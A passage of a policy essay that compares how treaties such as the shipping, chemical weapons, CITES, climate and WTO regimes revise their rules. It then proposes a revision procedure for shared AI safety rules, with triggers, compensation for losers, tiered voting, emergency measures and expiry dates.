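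The committee didn't put the framework to a vote in December 2026 either. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended this decision, saying that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The members instead agreed on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the measures they had agreed in 2025. The new rules would start in 2029 at the earliest.

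The dispute also held up three routine amendments that the committee had bundled with the framework. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments. One creates a zone in the North-East Atlantic with tighter limits on air pollution from ships. The committee adopted this amendment in spring 2026, once it considered it separately, as inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports. The amendment enters into force on 1 September 2027, and the zone takes effect 12 months later.

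### Technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its main duties separate from technical annexes, such as its lists of controlled chemicals. An amendment to the main duties needs votes in favour from a majority of all parties and no votes against. Every country that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect.

Article XV provides a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes. The head of the treaty's organisation (the OPCW) studies the proposal, and the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council is in favour and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If even one party objects, the proposal goes to the annual conference, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180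 days later. The whole procedure takes about a year if nobody objects.

The parties used this procedure in 1999 to make it easier to ship tiny amounts of the toxin saxitoxin for medical tests. Agreement was harder to reach after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals to the strictest list, and Russia made its own proposal. Russia objected to the Council's recommendation of the three countries' proposal, so the conference had to decide. In November 2019, the conference adopted that proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus, and both took effect in June 2020.

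That was the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments could evidently agree on a technical change while accusing each other over the attack that prompted it. It helped that a longer list applied to everyone and that no government openly defended the chemicals.

But the negotiators excluded the detailed rules for challenge inspections from the simplified procedure. In these inspections, one party can demand a search of another's territory at short notice.

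### Reservations under CITES

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets a two-thirds majority change the lists of protected animals and plants. A government must submit its proposal 150 days before the meeting. The change takes effect 90 days after the meeting for every party except those that enter a reservation within those 90 days. A party with a reservation is treated as a non-party for trade in that species.

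A majority of the countries in CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, can change its rules quickly because those that object can opt out by entering a reservation. In October 1989, the majority moved African elephants to the treaty's strictest list, which bans international commercial trade. Several southern African countries entered reservations, but the main buyers of ivory, including Japan and the United States, accepted the ban, so sellers had no legal market and the reservations were of little use to them.

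Reservations do much more damage when both buyers and sellers have them. Iceland, Norway and Japan hold reservations on some whales, so they can trade the meat among themselves without breaking the treaty. A right of reservation therefore works best when a country that opts out still needs to deal with countries that haven't.

### Consensus on climate and trade

The UN climate conference has used draft rules of procedure, except rule 42 on voting, since its first session in 1995 (UNFCCC). Saudi Arabia and Kuwait insisted on consensus for new protocols so they could block a strong agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*. Countries were already discussing binding emission targets, and, as in the shipping dispute, those with the most to lose fought over the procedure before others could use it against them.

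A determined chair can declare consensus despite a few objections. The Financial Express's *No consensus on what consensus is* reports that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to the climate convention itself in 1992, but the French chair brought down the gavel anyway. In 2012, the Qatari hosts ignored a Russian request to speak. How the rule works therefore depends on who is in the chair and how powerful the objectors are.

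Countries that want stronger action can also use the veto. At the COP31 summit in Turkey in November 2026, the EU, Britain, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected the proposed "Antalya Pact", which did not mention fossil fuels. Without a veto, they might have had to accept it. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the summit still adopted decisions on several separate subjects.

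Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who co-chaired the summit, complained that "you also need consensus to change consensus" (National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*). The convention's text is slightly less restrictive, since three-quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment as a last resort. But three-quarters of all parties would then have to ratify the amendment, and it would bind only those that had. The first obstacle is getting the conference to discuss an amendment at all. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed one on voting, which the conference again left "held in abeyance" on 9 November (Goodfellow 2026, *The COP we need*).

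The Indian researcher Indu Murthy doubts that voting would help much. She argues that a majority can't compel a country to reduce its emissions, and that countries that are repeatedly outvoted may leave. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, points out that consensus produced the Paris Agreement. These are good reasons to be cautious about voting on emission cuts, but weaker reasons to require consensus on an agenda or a reporting format.

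The WTO's founding agreement allows votes when consensus fails, but members almost never hold them. The negotiations that began in Doha in 2001 never reached the broad agreement they aimed for. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals court has been unable to hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. Amendments can be slow even after members agree on them. Members approved one on access to medicines in December 2005, but it took until January 2017 for two-thirds of them to accept it.

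### Rough consensus on the internet

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) notes that the IETF has no formal membership and that anyone can join its mailing lists or attend its three meetings a year. Nobody has to adopt the standards it publishes.

Working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) decide by rough consensus. Someone publishes a draft, and the participants raise technical objections. The group has to consider each objection but doesn't have to satisfy the person who made it. The chair then judges whether the group broadly agrees, sometimes by asking people to hum. Counting heads doesn't settle the matter, because a company could send fifty employees to the meeting. Anyone who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal.

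The IETF revises a standard by publishing a new one that replaces it. TLS 1.3, which encrypts much of web traffic, took about four years and 28 drafts before it was published in 2018. The old versions kept working, so companies could switch when they were ready. The IETF formally retired two of them in 2021.

Commercial conflict can slow this procedure. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied why the IETF took longer and longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003. He used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was. Groups with more commercial participation took longer to finish standards, but he did not find the same slowdown for documents that only provided information. This suggests companies were delaying decisions that affected their profits. Growing technical complexity doesn't easily explain the difference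 between the two kinds of document, though it could explain part of a general slowdown.

### Fixed terms, reviews and escape clauses

An expiry date can also make an agreement easier to revise. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that states were more likely to choose a fixed term, and more likely to include an escape clause, when they were uncertain how an agreement would affect them. An escape clause lets a party suspend its duties in specified circumstances.

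When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, its term was limited to 25 years, partly because countries without nuclear weapons were unsure how it would affect them. In 1995, having seen how it worked, the parties extended it indefinitely.

Koremenos also describes how coffee producers and consumers managed export quotas through a series of agreements lasting a few years each. Each renewal gave them a chance to update the quotas as bargaining power shifted. But in 1989 they failed to agree, the quotas collapsed and coffee prices fell sharply. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, and its term ended in February 2026 without a successor treaty. A fixed term pressures the parties to negotiate, but it works badly if one of them would be content with no agreement.

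A review clause is safer because the old rule continues if the review fails, but this also weakens the pressure to agree. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it. They could not agree on a final document in 2015 or 2022, and the treaty's text has never changed.

Escape clauses are for temporary problems. Under WTO rules, a country can protect an industry from a sudden rise in imports, but it must first investigate and show serious harm. The protection can last up to four years, or eight if extended. Without these conditions, any government could call a fall in profits an emergency, so outsiders must be able to check the facts for an escape clause to work.

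### How much credit the procedures deserve

Easy procedures may have a good record partly because governments choose them for easy subjects. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar argument about compliance in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They suggested that states often keep their agreements because the agreements require little that the states wouldn't have done anyway.

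Shipping rules help to separate the two explanations. After the parties to SOLAS replaced formal acceptance with tacit acceptance, changes on much the same subject as before began to take effect, so the procedure probably helped. The same committee considered the Net-Zero Framework and the North-East Atlantic zone under the same procedure but adopted only the zone, so the procedure was not enough when powerful governments strongly opposed the change.

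Tacit acceptance therefore works well when states neglect to approve a change, but poorly when they oppose it. The same is probably true of the simplified procedure for changing chemical weapons rules. The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging, because banning a major industrial chemical was a significant change. But its parties had fairly similar aims by the time they made the largest adjustments, and they compensated many of the countries that faced the highest costs.

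### What carries over to AI

AI rules could separate lasting duties from technical details, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The EU AI Act already does something similar with its computing threshold. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities might last for years, while the list of tests could change often. Mueller and Yoo note that detailed specifications give clearer guidance but go out of date sooner. The parties would still have to agree on which changes count as technical. A new format for test results probably does, but lowering the limit on computing power might not, because it could cost a company billions of dollars.

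Tacit acceptance would be less useful among the six companies in the White House Accord than among 175 governments, because six companies can simply be asked for an answer. It could help more with a large AI treaty, in which many governments might support a new test but be slow to ratify it. An equivalent of the tonnage rule would let states that controlled half of the world's AI computing power block a change, and the United States might be able to do so alone. That would be unpopular, but a rule that the United States rejected would leave out most of the leading developers anyway.

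Existing timetables are too slow for AI. An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol normally takes effect at least a year after it is proposed, because it requires six months' notice before adoption and another six months afterward. Even shipping rules that nobody opposes take well over a year. Anthropic revised its safety framework about once every four months. A smaller group could set much shorter periods because it wouldn't have to wait for dozens of ministries to respond, but companies would still need time to build and check new tests.

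Reservations are risky when a single party can cause a disaster. A country that keeps trading in a protected species does limited harm if few others will buy from it, but a developer that opts out of a security test could release a dangerous model that affects everyone. Reservations are easier to accept for a reporting format, or for a rule that customers and other governments can enforce by refusing to deal with a developer that opts out.

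The biggest difference between the Montreal Protocol and AI rules may be monitoring. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that air measurements showed emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since 2012. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A company that secretly trains a model or skips a test leaves no comparable trace in the air. Governments could copy the Protocol's voting rule and still gain little from tightening limits if nobody can tell who is exceeding them.

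## What procedure would suit shared AI rules?

AI rules need a faster revision procedure than most treaties have, and it must work even if the parties can't easily check on each other. One possible procedure has seven steps:

1. A date or an event obliges the parties to consider a revision.
2. The parties and some outsiders have two weeks to submit proposals.
3. Independent experts have 30 days to report on what each proposal would achieve.
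4. Each party has two weeks to state what it would gain or lose, and the experts check the figures.
5. The parties vote within a week, under a voting rule that depends on the kind of revision.
6. The new rule starts 30 days later, provided enough parties have accepted it.
7. After a year, the parties review whether it has worked.

A new rule could then take effect about three months after the trigger, while an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol normally takes at least a year. No group of developers or states has tried the whole sequence, and the time limits are guesses. Some steps exist in aviation or EU law, and others appear only in draft bills and treaties. The rest are inferences from game theory and from how other agreements have worked.

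### What starts a revision

The simplest trigger for a revision is a fixed date. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil under which states would meet at least once a year to review a limit on the computing power used for training. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, developers could get three times as much out of the same limit by the next annual meeting, but only about 1.3 times as much if states met quarterly.

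An event can also start a revision. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top grade for updating to policies that are reopened when specific technological advances occur. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes that every AI governance document state the conditions under which it stops being valid. The proposal is based on DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools that defines which changes require a new approval. Under DO-330, the applicant has the burden of proving that a change doesn't matter.

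The aviation standard is in use, but the AI version is only a proposal. According to the same paper, no current AI governance instrument states when it goes out of date. The EU's Code of Practice comes fairly close, since a company must reassess its safety framework early if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. But the company decides whether it has such a reason.

A rule on testing AI models could name events that would trigger a review, such as evidence that models can reliably recognise a test, or an accident that the tests should have prevented. Relying on one measure is risky. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that laws based on the scale of pretraining, the first main stage of training, could run into serious problems if capabilities improve in other ways. A fixed review date is a useful backup in case nobody notices an event or the parties disagree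 about whether it happened.

A trigger should lead to a vote as well as a report. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned in August 2021 that the draft EU AI Act did not address general-purpose models. Lawmakers agreed on rules for them in December 2023. Uuk, who helped shape those rules, sees this as evidence that the EU can adapt. It is, but the agreement came 28 months after the warning, and by his own account it was ChatGPT that made the problem politically impossible to ignore.

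Frequent reviews also have drawbacks, because developers may put off investing in safety if they expect the rule to change soon. The parties could wait six months before reconsidering a rejected proposal, unless someone brings new evidence.

### Who may propose a revision

In the five-developer vote, A, B and C chose rule two, although rule one was better for the group as a whole. If only those three could propose rules, rule one might never reach a vote. Every member should therefore be able to propose them.

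Critics of AI regulation worry that the largest companies will write the rules even if everyone may propose them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that these companies often present their internal practices as best practice, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different technology will struggle to comply. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules in June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the strictest failed.

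None of this proves that companies controlled the result. Legislators may copy industry practice because they know companies can follow it, and developers often understand the tests better than anyone else. But a company that drafts a revision, supplies the evidence for it and votes on it has too much influence.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that groups other than AI companies might also capture a central regulator. Lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry could try to use it to protect themselves from competition with AI. The paper proposes private governance instead, but a private body might depend even more on the companies it oversees.

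*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, would include all stakeholders in governance. If each of them had a veto, very little would change. A reasonable compromise is to let smaller developers, researchers and civil-society groups make proposals and challenge the evidence, but not let any of them block a decision. To keep the number of proposals manageable, the experts could select a few of the outside ones for a vote.

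### Who establishes the facts

The experts should report on questions such as how often a monitoring tool catches cheating and how much a test reduces risk. They should let the parties decide how to divide the gains.

The EU has tried part of this with a scientific panel that advises on how to classify and evaluate AI models and can alert the Commission to risky ones. Uuk reports that the panel has 60 members, none of whom may have ties to AI providers. This rule protects the panel's independence but excludes many of the people who know the latest models best.

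Independent experts also need current information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU will struggle to enforce "state of the art" evaluations if regulators lack timely information about what AI agents can do. Companies can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments through periodic reports, which may not be enough. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the missing information if their contracts let them report to the experts.

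Any deadline for the experts raises the question of what happens if they miss it. A US bill introduced in November 2026 would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish in time. This rule would prevent officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it could reward a developer that is slow to answer questions. A better deadline would pause while reviewers wait for the developer's answers.

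### Making the winners pay

At the fourth step, the parties could accept a duty to compensate anyone who loses from a revision, bringing their payoff back to what it was under the old rule. In the five-developer vote, D and E each got 4 under the old rule and get 2 under rule two, so A, B and C would have to pay them 4 in total. If the three split this equally, each pays about 1.33 and keeps about 5.67.

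| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule one** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 27 |
| **Rule two without compensation** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| **Rule two with compensation** | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 4 | 4 | 25 |

A, B, D and E now prefer rule one. Only C still prefers rule two, so rule one wins by four votes to one.

Even with unequal shares, A, B and C can't all do better under rule two than under rule one. After paying D and E, they have 17 between them, the same total they get under rule one. But the group should still set the shares before the vote. Otherwise A, C and D could pass rule two, make B pay 3 and give themselves more than they would get under rule one.

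The duty can also help a good revision pass. In the earlier example of stricter tests, C, D and E voted no because one of them would gain 4 and the other two would lose 3 each, and nobody knew which one would gain. If the three winners (A, B and one of the others) had to compensate the two losers, each winner would pay 2. C, D and E would then each have a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 and no risk of a loss, so all five would vote yes. To stop the winners from cancelling the payments later, the group could require four votes to change the duty.

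These results depend on the parties knowing the payoffs. A and B prefer rule one only if they would each have to pay more than 1 in compensation under rule two, which means more than 3 in total from the three winners. If the group recognises less than three quarters of what D and E lose, rule two wins again. The losers may also exaggerate. If D and E each claim that rule two would leave them with 1 instead of 2, the winners have to pay 6. That does no harm here because rule one is better anyway, but exaggeration could defeat a revision that was the best available.

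The parties must also be able to transfer payoffs, which is harder for governments than for companies. If compensation is impossible, the duty gives each losing party a veto.

The duty to compensate shouldn't cover every loss. A developer that has been exposing the public to danger has no good claim to payment for stopping. A developer has a better claim if a new test costs it far more than it costs rivals only because its models work differently. The fund that paid many of the developing countries' costs under the Montreal Protocol is evidence that parties can agree on compensation, but it is an inference that a similar duty would suit AI rules.

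### Different votes for different revisions

A single voting rule would make small changes too slow or large changes too easy. The decision rules in the table are suggestions for a group of five developers, and nobody has tried them together.

| Kind of revision | Example | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical update** | A new version of an existing test | Takes effect after 30 days unless two members object |
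| **Tightening** | An additional safety test | Three votes, if the experts find that it reduces risk |
| **Loosening** | Dropping a test | Four votes, if the experts find that it adds little risk |
| **Change in who bears the cost** | A shared laboratory that suits some models better | Three votes, with compensation for the losers |
| **Emergency measure** | A temporary ban on one use of a model | An independent director acts at once, and the measure lapses after 30 days unless three members extend it |

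Technical updates would pass by tacit acceptance, as in the shipping treaties. Because someone might present a burdensome change as a technical one, two objections should be enough to send a proposal to a vote. The experts would then decide which kind of revision it is, and a revision of more than one kind would have to meet the conditions for each.

Compensation makes no sense for a change that only shifts costs from one party to another. If the group moved audit fees from small companies to large ones, the small companies would have to pay their savings back to the large ones. The parties should agree on a formula for sharing such fees when they first adopt the rule.

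In a voluntary group, a limit on computing power should still need the consent of every member whose departure would defeat it.

China and the United States are unlikely to accept majority votes on their security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that gives each of them a veto. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The two countries are the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A technical body can change the treaty's limit on training, initially 10²⁴ calculations, but either country can veto the change. The limit can therefore change without a new agreement each time, though in a serious dispute the old limit stays.

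### Should rules be easier to tighten than to loosen?

The argument for making rules easier to tighten than to loosen depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose keeping a useless test does the developers 1 unit of harm, while dropping a useful one does them 9 units on average because of the accidents it would have prevented. They should drop the test only if they are more than 90 percent sure that it is useless.

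Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) expects states to lower the treaty's thresholds over time as algorithms improve. Proposed changes to a US bill also favour stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act, which covers the most powerful AI models, would originally have stopped states from imposing certain new duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that more protective state laws would survive. A state could then set stricter rules than the federal ones on its own, but would need Congress to act before it could set looser ones. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

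The strongest objection is that mistaken restrictions will pile up. Suppose the group adopts one mistaken restriction a year, and each has a 50 percent chance of repeal in any later year. In the long run, about two will be in force at a time. If a stricter vote reduces the chance of repeal to 10 percent, the number rises to about ten. Some of these restrictions could make AI less safe, for instance if engineers had to spend their time on an outdated test instead of a better one.

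Companies that benefit from a restriction will also defend it. If repeal needs four votes out of five, two large developers can block repeal of an expensive test that mainly hurts their smaller rivals. A developer that foresees this may vote against even a useful restriction, as it may under a continuing status quo. Making rules harder to loosen can therefore lead to fewer strict rules.

A trial period would reduce these problems. Three votes could repeal a new restriction until the experts had confirmed that it works. After that, repeal would require four. Developers could try a test that looked promising on limited evidence without having to keep it if it failed.

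Loosening a rule should still require evidence, because those who want it loosened may simply want lower costs. When the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it intended to revise the AI Act, the Act was not yet fully in force, so there could be little evidence of how the whole Act worked in practice. Political commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. In March 2026, a Colorado working group released a draft to replace the state's AI law. Jones Walker, a law firm, says the draft would drop the law's mandatory impact assessments and annual reviews. Either revision might be an improvement, but the case for it should depend on what the old requirements achieved and what they cost.

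### Emergency measures

Three months is too long to wait in an emergency. MIRI's draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the training limit immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so China or the United States could end it by withholding approval. This protects well against abuse, but the procedure would fail if the danger lasted longer than a month and one government wanted to resume training. A larger group could instead let a majority extend the change.

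Governments already take emergency action without an agreed procedure. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models because of an alleged safety vulnerability. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the order was so hard to follow that Anthropic suspended the models for all its customers. Cato also calls the evaluation behind the order obscure and debatable. If the government had published its criteria and a time limit in advance, Anthropic would have known what it had to prove and how long the suspension could last.

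Officials could easily evade a time limit by issuing the same order again every month, so a second order should require new evidence or a vote. Some emergencies also call for looser rules, such as when a developer needs to release a security fix before finishing the usual tests. The same 30-day limit could apply to these exceptions.

### When the new rule starts

The old rule should stay in force until the new one meets its starting condition, which should cover both acceptances and working monitoring.

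Companies also need time to prepare. The EU AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were on the market before August 2025. A long transition like this lowers the cost of complying with a new rule, but developers may hurry to release models before the cut-off date. Thirty days should be enough for a new reporting format, while a rule that requires new hardware would need much longer.

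### Expiry dates

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends expiry and review clauses, so that obsolete rules don't survive through inertia, and explicit criteria for judging whether a policy has worked. Parties should agree on these criteria when they adopt a rule, because each will later be tempted to choose the ones that suit it.

An expiry date makes a review hard to avoid, but it helps whoever would lose least without the rule. Suppose a rule gives A and B 6 each, while without it A would get 5 and B only 1. If the rule is about to expire and they split the gains from renewing it equally, A ends up with 8 and B with 4. If the rule stays in force during the talks, B can refuse any deal that gives it less than 6.

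Congress has considered expiry dates for AI rules. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft from June 2026, would require large developers to hire independent auditors every six months. It would also stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. Both provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors later split the draft into several bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

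The Cato Institute worries that three years is too short, because the government would build a complex system of oversight that could soon disappear. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, thinks three years is too long to stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he says in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the same computing power could do 27 times as much after three years.

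The draft cleverly gives both developers and their critics a reason to negotiate, because if Congress did nothing, developers would escape the audits but lose their protection from state laws. These incentives would be unbalanced if one side cared much more about what it stood to lose.

Parties can adjust how much pressure an expiry date creates. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, lists several choices, including the length of the first period, whether an extended rule faces another review, and the vote needed for an extension. If an extension needs four votes out of five, two developers that want no rule can end it, but they can't if an extension needs only three.

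For most AI safety rules, a compulsory vote is safer than automatic expiry, because the old rule continues if the vote fails. Expiry suits emergency powers and experimental restrictions better, because the parties adopt them before they have much evidence. If the parties want a firmer deadline for an ordinary rule, they could let the experts' recommended version apply temporarily until they agree on a version of their own. A party that expected to dislike the experts' version would have a reason to agree before the deadline, but the experts would gain considerable power over the result.
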